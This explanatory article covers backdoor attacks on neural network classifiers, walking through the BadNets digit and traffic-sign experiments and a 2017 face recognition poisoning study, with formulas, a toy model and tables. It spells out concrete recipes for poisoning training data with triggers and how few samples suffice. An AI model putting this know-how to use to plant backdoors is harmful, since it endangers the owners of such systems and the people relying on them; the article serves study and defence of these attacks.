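# Backdoor attacks in neural networks: triggers, the 2017 face recognition study, and why further training may not remove them

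## What a backdoor in a neural network is

A backdoor in a neural network is a behaviour that someone has trained into the network and that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, the trigger. On all other inputs the network works as its owner expects. The word comes from computer security, where it means malicious code that an attacker plants in a system to let in anyone who enters, for example, a particular password. In a neural network, the hidden behaviour is stored in the same numbers that produce its normal outputs, so no separate code is needed. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) dates the first demonstrations to 2017. Some researchers call a backdoor a "trojan".

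Suppose a company replaces its key cards with a face recognition lock that opens the meeting rooms to all staff and the safe room only to the director. The lock has worked well for months, but it mistakes anyone wearing a certain pair of red-framed glasses for the director and lets them into the safe room. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) use a very similar case, an office badge system that recognises faces, to motivate their work in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*.

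### Classifiers, weights and training

The software in the lock is a classifier: it takes an input, here a photograph, and picks one label from a fixed list, here the names of the 100 employees. A neural network does this in layers. The photograph enters as a long list of pixel values. The first layer multiplies these values by numbers called weights, adds them up in many different combinations and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function. The second layer does the same to the results of the first, and so on. In the notation of Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, layer *i* computes

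aᵢ = φ(wᵢ aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where aᵢ₋₁ is the output of the layer before, wᵢ holds the weights, bᵢ holds constants called biases, and φ is the non-linear function. The last layer gives one probability for each employee, and the classifier returns the name with the highest. A lock would normally add a threshold, so that a face with no clear winner opens nothing.

The network gets its weights from training. The company collects photographs, labels each with the right name, and runs an algorithm that adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the labels. Image classifiers mostly use the cross-entropy loss. For a single photograph, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the labelled name. It is about 0.01 if that probability is 99% and about 4.6 if it is 1%. The algorithm averages the loss over the examples and changes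 the weights in small steps to reduce that average. It doesn't check whether the company would want the network to learn a given association between picture and name. Any regularity in the labelled examples that lowers the loss can end up in the weights.

A network with many weights can fit its training photographs very closely, so a good score on them proves little. The company therefore sets some photographs aside before training and tests the network on these held-out data. The share it gets right is its accuracy.

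### Triggers, target labels and poisoned samples

Suppose the lock's training set held 10,000 photographs, and an attacker added 50 more. Each of the 50 shows a different face wearing the same red-framed glasses, and each is labeled with the director's name. They are poisoned samples, meaning training examples that an attacker has added or altered to insert a backdoor. The glasses are the trigger, which Chen and colleagues call the key. The director's name is the target label, the answer the attacker wants whenever the trigger is present. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a 2025 survey, calls poisoning with false labels like these "dirty-label" and poisoning that leaves the labels correct "clean-label".

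The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned samples divided by the total number of training samples. For the lock it is 50 out of 10,050, or just under 0.5%. Guo and colleagues calculate it this way, but Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) divide by the number of clean samples alone in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*. The choice hardly matters at half a percent, but with 1,000 poisoned pictures and 9,000 clean ones, the first method gives 10% and the second 11.1%.

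The company then trains the network in the usual way. Guo and colleagues write the quantity that training minimises as two sums, one over the clean examples and one over the poisoned ones:

total loss = Σ L(clean examples) + Σ L(poisoned examples)

Both sums use the same loss function L, and the attacker has not changed the training algorithm. Both sums are small when the weights give ordinary faces their correct names and give any face in the red-framed glasses the director's name.

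### Why one measure is not enough

Two measures describe the result of a backdoor attack. Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs without the trigger that the network classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of test inputs with the trigger that the network assigns to the target label.

The second figure needs some care. If a tester puts the glasses on all 100 employees, the director included, then a perfectly honest lock that recognises everybody will still "succeed" once in 100 tries, when the director walks up. In a task with ten classes of equal size the same mistake would credit an attack with 10% before it had done anything. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) therefore counts only inputs that do not already belong to the target class:

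attack success rate = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t, given that y ≠ t ]

Here x is a test input, y its true label, T(x) that input with the trigger applied, f the network and t the target label. Guo and colleagues also exclude the target class.

Attack success rate and clean accuracy can each be misleading alone. A face recognition lock that identifies everyone as the director has an attack success rate of 100%, but its clean accuracy is 1%, so the company would quickly reject it. A lock without a backdoor has high clean accuracy and an attack success rate near zero. A backdoor that is useful to an attacker scores high on both measures, and researchers still report them together, as *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) does. Chen and colleagues also check that a wrong key, such as a different pair of glasses, does not open the safe room, because people would soon discover a trigger that worked with any glasses.

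High accuracy on clean inputs is not evidence that a network has no backdoor. If a backdoored network and a network without a backdoor return the same name for every photograph in the test set, they get the same score, even if they would return different names for a visitor in red-framed glasses. Even a test set ten times as large would not reveal the difference if none of its pictures included the glasses. Gu and colleagues describe a customer who accepts any network whose accuracy on private held-out data reaches an agreed minimum. The attacker has to reach that minimum but does not need to see the customer's data to do it.

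The tester could in principle try out triggers, but would have to guess whether to look for glasses, an earring, a sticker or a faint pattern of pixels, and then which one. The attacker also has good reason to pick something unusual. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, note that an effective trigger must be rare in normal operation. If a third of the staff wore red frames, the lock would mistake them for the director in its first week, which could expose the backdoor. Some defences search for the trigger automatically, but they generally assume a fixed pattern.

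### Three positions for the attacker

What the victim obtained from a third party determines how much an attacker can do and how much the victim can do about it. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) distinguish the following cases in *Backdoor Learning*.

| What the attacker does | What the attacker can change | What the defender can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies some training examples | The training data | The data, the training procedure, the model and the handling of inputs |
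| Runs the whole training for the victim | The data and the training procedure | The finished model and the handling of inputs |
| Publishes a finished model | The data, the training procedure and the model | The handling of inputs, and the model if its files are available |

An attacker who can only add training examples has the least power but also needs the least access. Chen and colleagues assume an insider on the team that collects the photographs, who doesn't know the network's design or the rest of the training set. If the training data come from the open internet, an outsider may also be able to add examples.

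An attacker could plausibly control the whole training run, because training is expensive and many users rent the computing power. Gu and colleagues report that two days before the 2017 deadline of NIPS, a large machine learning conference, the price of one 16-processor cloud machine reached its ceiling of $144 an hour, which they take as a sign of demand. A dishonest provider could poison the data, change the settings of the learning algorithm or even write the weights by hand. It would only have to return a network with the design the customer ordered and the accuracy the customer expects.

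Trained models are even easier to get. Public repositories offer thousands, and Dunnett and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants used weights from third parties. Someone who downloads a model never sees the poisoned samples, whereas the company with the lock could at least look through its 10,050 photographs and notice that 50 people have the same glasses.

Li and colleagues observe that an attack designed for an attacker in a weaker position also works for one in a stronger position, so an experiment that poisons only data is relevant to all three cases. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because it requires some control over training. The incidents they list involve systems that kept updating on material from outside, such as a Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted in less than a day in 2016. They describe none of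 these incidents as a backdoor.

### Adversarial examples and poisoning that lowers accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that an already trained network misclassifies it, even if nobody has tampered with the network. Gu and colleagues compare such inputs to "bugs in non-malicious models", whereas an attacker puts a backdoor in the network deliberately. Glasses can be used in either attack. Sharif and colleagues printed spectacle frames with patterns that misled unmodified face recognition systems, but Chen and colleagues point out that those frames had to be specially made for each wearer. With a backdoor, the glasses can be an ordinary pair from a shop, and different people can wear them, because training has already tied them to the target label.

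Adversarial examples require control over the input when the model is used. A backdoor attack through poisoned data requires control over both that input and the training data. Vassilev and colleagues find this combination in no other class of attack.

Gu and colleagues expect backdoors to remain a threat even if somebody solves the problem of adversarial examples, because neural networks are meant to recognise particular properties of inputs and treat those inputs differently. If one employee always wore red frames, a network that used the frames to help identify her would be working as intended. Vassilev and colleagues report a related theoretical result by Khaddaj and others that, without some assumption about the attack, one cannot tell a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. Whether an association counts as a backdoor therefore depends partly on who put it there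 and why.

Poisoning can also have a cruder aim, called availability poisoning, which is to make the model bad at its job. In early attacks on spam filters, the attacker sent spam full of words from legitimate mail, and the filter that trained on it then blocked legitimate mail too. A similar attack on the lock would mix up the names on so many training photographs that the door stopped recognising the staff. The failure would be obvious in use, and it would also show up in the usual test, which measures accuracy on held-out photographs. Because that test uses only ordinary inputs, it detects this kind of poisoning but misses a backdoor, which has little effect on them.

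### Further training and the hope of a clean model

Few organisations train a large network from scratch. Transfer learning means adapting a trained model to a new task. One way to do this is fine-tuning, which means training the model further, usually on less data and for fewer steps than the original training. The company with the lock might download a network trained on the faces of thousands of celebrities and replace its last layer with a new one that has 100 outputs for its own staff. It could then make small adjustments to the whole network, or keep the earlier layers fixed and train only the new one.

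This works because different layers do different jobs. The early and middle layers, together called the feature extractor, turn a photograph into an internal representation, a list of numbers that records which shapes and textures are present. The last layer uses that list to produce the answer. Edges and eye sockets look much the same in photographs of celebrities and accountants, so the company can reuse the feature extractor and save most of the cost.

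Further training also looks like a natural remedy for a backdoor. The defender needs access to the weights and a small set of trusted examples, but does not need to know the trigger, or even whether there is one. According to *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023), this set is usually 1 to 10% of the size of the training data. For the lock, that would be 100 to 1,000 photographs, which the company could take itself in an afternoon. Li and colleagues give fine-tuning on a small clean set as an example of what a customer can do after an untrusted platform has trained the model.

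Further training on clean photographs might remove the backdoor, because each training step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the current examples. The clean photographs include no strangers in red-framed glasses labelled as the director, so nothing in them reinforces that association, and it might fade as the weights change to fit the new examples. But if nobody in the clean photographs wears the glasses, the association causes no errors for training to correct.

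## How poisoned data inserts a backdoor: the 2017 BadNets digit and traffic-sign experiments

The trigger's rarity also explains how a backdoor can get into the weights without disrupting the network's other answers. Gu and colleagues showed this in 2017 with networks that classify handwritten digits and US traffic signs, and named the backdoored networks BadNets. Vassilev and colleagues credit them with the first backdoor poisoning attack.

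### Copying, marking and relabelling

The attacker in these experiments is a company that trains networks for customers and must use the design each customer orders. If the company could change the design, it could easily build a backdoor by adding a second network that detects the trigger and a final layer that replaces the normal answer when the trigger is detected. But a customer who looked at the design would see the extra parts. Gu and colleagues therefore asked whether changing only the weights of the original design could produce the same behavior.

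They let training find those weights, in four steps:

1. Pick some of the training images at random and copy them.
2. Add the trigger to each copy.
3. Give each copy the label that the attacker wants.
4. Put the copies in with the originals and train the network on all of them.

The originals keep their correct labels, so the training set may contain both a picture of a 7 labelled "7" and a copy labelled "8" with a bright dot in the corner. Because the pen strokes are the same in both pictures, the network can fit both labels only by using the dot.

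Researchers still use this method as a reference point. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) describes BadNets as pasting a white square over part of an image, then training on the poisoned and clean sets together. It presents later attacks as attempts to improve on BadNets, for example by making the trigger invisible.

### Why one network can fit both sets of labels

The total loss is again a clean loss summed over the original images plus an attack loss summed over the marked copies. The same weights determine both losses, but both can be small because the trigger makes each copy a different input from its original. If the attacker relabelled the copies without adding the trigger, the training set would contain the same picture twice, once as a 7 and once as an 8. The network could then do no better than give each label a probability of 50%, at a loss of 0.69 per picture.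 With the trigger added, the network can give "7" a probability of 99% for the original and "8" a probability of 99% for the copy, which reduces the loss on each to about 0.01.

This works only if the network has room for the extra rule. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, describe the outcome as "learning two classifiers in one" and measure the room by what they call memorization capacity. This is the largest number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that a type of model can label in any way while still classifying ordinary inputs correctly. They prove that a backdoor attack exists if the capacity is at least one for the inputs that a trigger can produce. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates the other half of the result, that the attacker cannot succeed if the capacity is zero.

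### A toy model

A made-up model with two adjustable numbers shows how training keeps the two rules apart. The model only decides whether an image belongs to the target label. It computes a score and turns the score into a probability p:

score = b + v·t

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Here t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, b sets how readily the model gives the target label to an ordinary image, and v is the weight on the trigger. If b = −4 and v = 8, the score is −4 without the trigger and +4 with it, so adding the trigger raises the probability of the target label from about 1.8% to about 98.2%.

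Training changes each number according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss rises as that number rises. For the cross-entropy loss the gradients are

gradient on b = p − y

gradient on v = (p − y)·t

where y is 1 if the example carries the target label and 0 otherwise. Every clean example has t = 0, so its gradient on v is exactly zero, whatever its label and however wrong the model is about it. Clean examples never push v up or down.

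The poisoned examples raise v during training. Suppose that v starts at 0 and b is already −4. The model gives a marked copy a 1.8% probability of the target label, but the training target is 100%. The loss on that copy is about 4.0 and the gradient with respect to v is −0.98, so training increases v. By the time v reaches 8, the loss on that copy has fallen to about 0.02 and the gradient is close to zero.

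None of this affects an ordinary image. Its score is b + v·0, which is −4 whether v is 0, 8 or 80. The marked copies also pull b upwards at first, but a higher b makes the model worse on clean images, and those pull it back. In the end the two losses do not compete, because the clean loss depends only on b and the attack loss only on b + v. Whatever value of b suits the clean images, training can choose a v that suits the marked ones. (The zero gradient also bears on whether later training on clean data can remove a backdoor, which a later section takes up.)

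### How far the toy model carries over

A real network has no input called t, but images often contain something close to it. In the digit experiment, Gu and colleagues put the trigger in the bottom right corner after checking that this corner is dark in every clean image, so a bright pixel there distinguishes poisoned images from clean ones.

Manoj and Blum prove a more general version for simple classifiers that add up weighted features and check whether the total is positive. If some feature is zero for all ordinary inputs, an attacker can use a trigger that makes it non-zero and leaves the useful features unchanged. A learner that minimises its training errors will then classify ordinary inputs well and most triggered ones wrongly. If the inputs have far more dimensions than the ordinary data occupy, a randomly chosen trigger will probably work, so the attacker doesn't need to know what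 the data look like.

They also describe a case in which the attack fails. Suppose a clear gap separates the two classes, the trigger moves an input by no more than the width of that gap, and the learner limits the size of its weights accordingly. With enough poisoned examples, no allowed weights then fit the whole training set with the required margin. The training loss stays above zero, so a learner who expected a perfect fit would notice a problem.

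The two rules are also less cleanly separated in an image network than in the toy model. The digit network is a convolutional network, so its early layers consist of filters, small grids of weights that slide across the whole picture. A filter that responds to a bright dot in the corner also passes over the pen strokes, so clean images can have some effect on its weights. Training has to find filters and later weights that keep the two rules separate, and only an experiment can show whether it does.

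An ordinary feature can also act as a trigger, even when nobody has poisoned the data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) points to models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Pasting antlers onto a picture of something else makes these models more likely to classify it as a deer.

### Ninety-one attacks on handwritten digits

For the first experiment, Gu and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of the digits 0 to 9. Their network has two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers. Trained on unpoisoned data, it classifies 99.5% of test images correctly. They tried two triggers, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels.

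In the single-target version, the attacker picks one digit and one wrong answer, for example so that the network classifies a marked 1 as a 5. Ten digits with nine wrong answers each give 90 such attacks, and Gu and colleagues ran all of them with the single-pixel trigger. The error on clean images was between 0.45% and 0.67%, compared with 0.5% for the network without a backdoor. The least successful attack, turning 1 into 5, still produced the attacker's chosen answer on 99.91% of marked images.

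The other version, called all-to-all, is harder. The network must label every marked digit as the next one up: a 3 as a 4, a 4 as a 5 and presumably a 9 as a 0. The backdoored network's average error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for the honestly trained network. That difference is about two of MNIST's 10,000 test images, so it is no real improvement. On marked images, the backdoored network's average error was 0.56%.

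The toy model could not carry out the all-to-all attack, because it adds a fixed amount to the score of only one label. Adding a separate fixed amount for each of the ten labels would not be enough either. To turn every 0 into a 1, the trigger would have to add more to the score for "1" than to the score for "0". It would also have to add more to "2" than to "1", and so on up to "9", and then more to "0" than to "9", which is impossible. The network therefore has to recognise both the digit and the trigger and combine the two. Gu and colleagues had pictured this as two digit networks side by side, one with its labels shifted, and a third network to choose between them, but a single network of the original design could carry out the attack.

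### How much of the data must be poisoned

Gu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate, with marked copies making up 10%, 33% or 50% of the training set. As the share rose, the error on clean images rose and the error on marked images fell, though both stayed between about 0.5% and 1.1%. This may be because adding marked copies gives the attack loss more weight in the total loss.

BadNets emphasises that the attack succeeds when "only" 10% of the training images are poisoned, but that is still a lot of data. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so an attacker would have to add nearly 6,700 marked copies to reach that share. The paper reports no result for a smaller share.

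In the theory of Manoj and Blum the share does not matter, only the number of poisoned examples. For their simple classifiers, the attack works once that number exceeds a constant times

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε

where d measures how complex the classifiers are, δ is the chance that the attack as a whole fails, and ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker is willing to fail. The size of the clean training set does not appear. If the victim collects ten times as much clean data, the poisoned share falls to about a tenth, but the attacker needs no extra examples. The proof assumes a learner that always finds the classifier with the fewest training errors, which nobody can guarantee for a deep network. Experiments point the same way, however: Khaddaj and colleagues cite an attack on a web-scale dataset that needed only about 100 poisoned examples.

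### Stop signs that become speed limits

Gu and colleagues say that a backdoored digit reader is hardly a threat. Their second experiment used 8,612 images of US traffic signs. The network, Faster R-CNN, found the signs in a picture from a car's camera and then classified each one as a stop sign, speed limit sign or warning sign.

The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. Gu and colleagues pasted them digitally onto the lower part of the sign. They used the box that the dataset records around each sign to position and scale the trigger, but they could not tilt it to match the sign because the data did not include the sign's angle.

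The main attack made the network classify stop signs bearing a trigger as speed-limit signs. The table gives the results, in per cent, for the clean network and for one backdoored network per trigger.

| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop signs classified correctly | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Clean speed limits classified correctly | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
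| Clean warning signs classified correctly | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| All clean signs classified correctly | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Marked stop signs classified as speed limits | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

All three backdoors worked on more than 90% of marked stop signs. Gu and colleagues' claim that accuracy on clean images dropped by less than 1% holds only for the yellow square and the flower. The bomb lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points overall and by 12 points on speed-limit signs. A customer who tested each type of sign separately would have had good reason to question that network. The overall average partly hides the larger drop, apparently because it counts every sign equally and the dataset contains fewer speed-limit signs than other signs. Speed limits were also the target label, and their accuracy fell with all three triggers, so the two rules were less cleanly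 separated than for digits.

A sticker on a sign might confuse any network, backdoored or not. Gu and colleagues checked this in a second attack, which gave each marked sign a random wrong label. The network without a backdoor still classified 82.0% of signs with a yellow square correctly, while the backdoored one managed only 1.3%. The square alone therefore lowers accuracy by about 8 points, and the backdoor accounts for nearly all of the failure. On clean signs, the backdoored network reached 86.4% accuracy, against 90.0% for the other network. Gu and colleagues call this "only marginally lower", though a customer with strict accuracy requirements might disagree.

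Finally, the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The network had seen only digital squares during training, so the backdoor carried over to a real piece of paper at least once. But one photograph doesn't show how often the attack would work at dusk, in rain or from further away. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) treats it as one example in a small body of research. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) found that existing backdoors in networks of this kind coped poorly with physical conditions. *FIGhost* (2025), which uses fluorescent ink as a trigger on traffic signs, also describes early digital attacks as hard to carry out in the physical world.

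### Neurons that respond to the trigger

Gu and colleagues then looked for the backdoor inside the networks. For the digits, they plotted the first-layer filters of two networks trained for the all-to-all attack, one using the single-pixel trigger and the other the pattern trigger. In each network, they found filters that appeared to be dedicated to detecting the trigger.

The traffic-sign networks had no such filters in the first layer. Gu and colleagues think this is partly because the trigger appears at many sizes and angles in the traffic-sign images, whereas the dot in the digit images never moves. Early layers mostly respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into shapes. The network may build its trigger detector in the same way.

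Gu and colleagues found neurons that respond to the trigger in the last convolutional layer, at the end of the feature extractor. They averaged each neuron's activity in that layer over clean images and over images with the trigger, then subtracted one average from the other. Three groups of neurons stood out. According to the paper, these fire if and only if the trigger is present, and the trigger doesn't affect the other neurons. Averages can't quite establish "if and only if", because firing on one clean image in a hundred would barely change a neuron's average. Still, the result is close to the toy model, where t corresponds to the activity of these groups and v to the weights that lead from them towards the answer.

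An inspector could therefore look for backdoors by examining neurons that stay inactive on every clean test image. Gu and colleagues propose a similar check of the parts of a network that never become active during validation. They expect it to be difficult because it is hard to explain what any part of a trained network does.

### What the trainer controls

Gu and colleagues inserted their backdoors with poisoned data, but their attacker runs the whole training, and the experiments used that control. In some of the digit attacks the training error did not settle at first, so they had to change the step size and the number of images processed at a time. Someone who only contributed photographs could not have done that and would probably never have learned that the attack had failed. The trainer can also choose any poisoning rate, measure both error rates before delivering the network, and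 start again if either is too high. The trainer can even edit the finished weights, as Gu and colleagues did when they amplified the trigger neurons before another user retrained the network on Swedish signs.

The results show that a standard network can contain a backdoor and still pass an accuracy test, but they do not show whether an outsider could insert one with a handful of pictures. A poisoning rate of 10% would mean adding more than 1,100 pictures of people in the same red-framed glasses to the face recognition lock's 10,000 photographs, and somebody would surely notice. Chen and colleagues, working at the same time, studied an attacker who can add only a few photographs.

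## The 2017 face recognition study: four ways of poisoning the training photos

Chen and four colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published their study in December 2017. They added 57 photographs to a training set of about 600,000, and the resulting network misidentified people wearing a particular pair of glasses as one chosen person about 90% of the time.

### An attacker who can only add photographs

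The attacker in this study does not know the network's design or weights and has seen none of the photographs the victim collected. The attacker supplies some labelled photographs, waits for the victim to train the network, and then tries the backdoor.

Earlier research on poisoning often let the attacker supply a large share of the data, such as 20%. Chen and colleagues aim to use only 5 to about 50 poisoned photographs, few enough for one dishonest member of a data collection team to slip in. They also want accuracy on clean photographs to stay above 95% and the key to be hard for people to see in the poisoned ones.

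They describe an attack by its target label yᵗ, its key k and a function Σ. The function turns the key into Σ(k), the set of all inputs that should activate the backdoor. If the key is a pair of glasses, Σ(k) contains every photograph of a face wearing them. The attacker adds n poisoned samples, all labelled yᵗ, and succeeds if

Pr[ f(x) = yᵗ ] is high for x in Σ(k)

with 90% as an example of "high". This definition does not exclude photographs of the target person, but with more than a thousand people in the data, that adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the attack success rate.

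### The data and the network

The photographs are frames from Tel Aviv University's *YouTube Faces*, a collection of 3,425 video clips of 1,595 people. Chen and colleagues used a version with the faces already cropped and aligned, and dropped everyone with fewer than 100 frames. That left 1,283 people and about 600,000 images. They divided the images into a training set, a set for making the attacker's poisoned samples, and a test set with ten images of each person. They kept the first two sets separate to simulate an attacker who has not seen the training data.

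The simulation is imperfect, because frames from the same clip can look almost identical. According to Tel Aviv University, 591 of the 1,595 people appear in only one clip. Even if the study kept everyone with more than one clip, 279 of its 1,283 people had only one, so their test images came from the same clip as their training images. The attacker's images came from the same collection too. To measure attack success, Chen and colleagues added the pattern to every face in the clean dataset, including the training images, so the digital results describe people whose faces the network had already been trained on.

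The network is DeepID, which Sun, Wang and Tang (2014) introduced in *Deep Learning Face Representation from Predicting 10,000 Classes*. Chen and colleagues' version has nine layers and takes images of 47 by 55 pixels. They trained it from scratch for 450 epochs (passes through the training data) and kept the model with the best test accuracy. Without poisoning, it correctly classified 99.94% of the training images and 97.83% of the test images.

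The system accepts a match only if the network gives the name a probability above 0.85. Otherwise it returns "not sure". The same threshold applies to attacks, so if the network gives a probability of 0.80 that a stranger in the glasses is the director, the attack fails.

DeepID picks from a fixed list of 1,283 names here, just as the lock picks from 100 employees. Many face recognition systems in use have no such list. Their network turns a face into a row of numbers called an embedding, and the system compares it with the stored embeddings of enrolled people. A company can enrol a new employee without retraining the network, and the director need not appear in the training data. Sun and colleagues had designed DeepID's internal features to work for people outside the training set.

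The 2017 results do not carry over directly to face recognition systems with an open list of people. Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, found that attacks designed for fixed lists work on basic classifiers but perform poorly when the list is open. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, studied an attack in which an accomplice enrols while wearing the trigger, and anyone who later wears it matches the accomplice. They found that an attacker can insert this kind of backdoor by poisoning the data, without changing the training procedure.

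### Four ways to make a poisoned photograph

**A single photograph as the key.** The attacker chooses one photograph k, for example of the attacker's own face, and makes slightly noisy copies of it:

Σ(k) = all images clip(k + δ), with every entry of δ between −5 and 5

Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and "clip" keeps the results within that range. The noise simulates small differences between cameras. The attacker labels every copy with the target's name.

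**A pattern over the whole picture.** Here the attacker takes photographs of various people and blends the same pattern k into each photograph x:

x′ = αk + (1 − α)x

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the pattern. If α is 0.2, a pixel in the pattern has the value 250, and the same pixel in the photograph has the value 100, the new value is 0.2 × 250 + 0.8 × 100 = 130. Chen and colleagues tried a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random coloured pixels as patterns.

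**An accessory pasted on the face.** Blending changes the whole image, which is hard to do to a live camera picture. The attacker can instead restrict the key to something a person could wear:

x′ᵢⱼ = kᵢⱼ where the accessory covers the face

x′ᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ everywhere else

The subscripts i and j give a pixel's position. Chen and colleagues found pictures of black-framed reading glasses and purple sunglasses on the internet and pasted them over the eyes in several sizes.

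**A faint accessory in training and a full-strength one at test time.** Anyone who looks at a photograph with pasted glasses can see them. To hide them, the attacker blends the glasses into the training photographs:

x′ᵢⱼ = αkᵢⱼ + (1 − α)xᵢⱼ where the accessory covers the face

x′ᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ everywhere else

In training, α is 0.2, so the pixel from the example again becomes 130. At test time, α is 1, so the pixel becomes 250, as if the person had put the glasses on. Chen and colleagues also photographed people in real glasses, but the results below all come from digitally edited images.

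### Five copies of one photograph

For the single-photo attack, Chen and colleagues picked a random photograph and a random wrong name, and added five noisy copies labeled with that name to the training set. After training, they tested the original photograph and 20 new noisy copies. They repeated this ten times with different photographs. The network gave the wrong name to all 210 test images, with probabilities close to 1. Clean accuracy was between 97.50% and 97.85%, close to the 97.83% without poisoning.

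The attack needs so few samples because the network only has to memorise one picture. The experiment shows that an attacker can attach a false name to a particular image, but not that the attacker could later gain access by standing in front of the camera. The noise changes each pixel value by at most 5, about 2% of the full range, whereas a new photograph of the same person in a different pose would change many pixels by far more.

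### A pattern that works better when it is stronger

A blended pattern has to work on many faces, so it needs more samples. The table shows the results, in per cent, for the random pattern with α at 0.2 in the training photographs.

| | 115 samples | 230 samples | 577 samples | 1,154 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, test α = 0.5 | 97.43 | 99.92 | 99.97 | 100 |
| Attack success, test α = 0.2 | 53.74 | 74.70 | 75.02 | 93.15 |
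| Attack success, test α = 0.1 | 1.83 | 5.06 | 6.80 | 14.17 |
| Clean accuracy | 97.82 | 97.90 | 97.73 | 97.72 |

With 115 samples, the attack worked on only about half of the images when the pattern was as strong as in training, but on 97.43% when it was two and a half times as strong. The attacker can therefore hide a faint pattern in the training data and use a much more visible version later.

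The toy model with the score b + v·t offers a possible explanation. Let t now be the strength of the pattern, and suppose training has produced b = −4 and v = 40. At a strength of 0.1, the score is 0 and the probability of the target label is 50%, well short of the required 85%. At 0.2, the score is 4 and the probability is 98.2%. At 0.5, the score is 16 and the probability is practically 100%. A real network's score need not rise linearly with strength, but Chen and colleagues did find that success rose steadily with the strength at test time. When they gave the network the pattern without a face, it always output the target label.

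The Hello Kitty cartoon worked at a much lower strength in training. With α at 0.02 in training and 0.2 at test time, the attack success rate was 83.00% with 115 poisoned samples and 99.89% with 577. An α of 0.02 changes a pixel value by about 5 at most, the same as the noise in the single-photo attack. The cartoon has to be this faint to go unnoticed in the training photos, because at 0.2 people clearly see it as a watermark, while the random pattern is still hard to notice.

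With 1,154 samples at α = 0.02, such a faint pattern also lowered clean accuracy to 95.59%, more than two points below the unpoisoned network. This may be because the poisoned photographs look almost the same as ordinary ones but are labeled with a different name, so the network has more trouble fitting both.

### Why faint black frames failed

Pasted glasses needed fewer poisoned photographs than the blended patterns. With medium-sized glasses at full strength, 57 poisoned photographs gave an attack success rate of around 90% for both reading glasses and sunglasses. Clean accuracy stayed between 97.5% and 98%.

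When Chen and colleagues made the glasses faint in the training photographs, the black frames needed about ten times as many poisoned photographs as the purple sunglasses. With 57 poisoned photographs, the medium purple sunglasses still worked more than 90% of the time, while the large black frames worked 7.25% of the time, which Chen and colleagues describe as an attack that "almost fails". Medium black frames worked only 22.13% of the time even with 115 poisoned photographs. With 577, every pair in every size they tried worked more than 90% of the time.

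Chen and colleagues suggest that sunglasses are easier for the network to associate with the target label than thin frames are, because sunglasses cover a larger region around the eyes.

The amount each covered pixel changes must matter as well as the area covered, since medium black frames did work with 57 samples at full strength. In the toy model the gradient on v is (p − y)·t, so an example with t = 0.2 raises v only a fifth as much as one with t = 1. A thin, faint frame covers few pixels and changes each one only slightly. The network can also fit a poisoned photograph by memorising the face instead of using the glasses. The single-photo attack showed that it can memorise a picture from five copies. If the frame is barely visible, memorising 57 faces may be the easier way to lower the loss, and the frame would then have little effect on a new face.

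Colour may also matter. Eyebrows, shadows and ordinary spectacles all put dark lines around the eyes, but few faces have a purple patch there. The black frames and purple sunglasses differ in both area and colour, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of one from the other.

### How small 57 photographs are

The 57 poisoned images make up roughly 0.01% of the training set of about 600,000. That is a thousandth of the smallest poisoning rate that Gu and colleagues reported for handwritten digits.

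The dataset has about 468 photographs per person on average, so 57 poisoned ones would be about a tenth of the photographs labelled as the target, a much larger share than they are of the whole dataset. Because some people have many more photographs than others, Chen and colleagues drew 90 photographs of each person at random in every epoch, which makes 40,500 draws per person over 450 epochs. If the target has 468 real photographs and 57 poisoned ones, training uses each poisoned photograph about 77 times.

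The next table repeats this arithmetic for the other sample counts. The figures are averages calculated from the published totals, not measurements. They don't account for the images set aside for testing and for the attacker, and they assume that training ran for all 450 epochs, although Chen and colleagues may have kept a version from an earlier epoch.

| Poisoned samples | Share of all photographs | Share of photographs under the target's name | Times training uses each one |
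|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0008% | 1% | 86 |
| 57 | 0.01% | 11% | 77 |
| 115 | 0.02% | 20% | 70 |
| 577 | 0.1% | 55% | 39 |
| 1,154 | 0.2% | 71% | 25 |

A set of 577 poisoned samples is small compared with the whole training set, as Chen and colleagues note, but it would make up more than half of the photographs under an average target's name.

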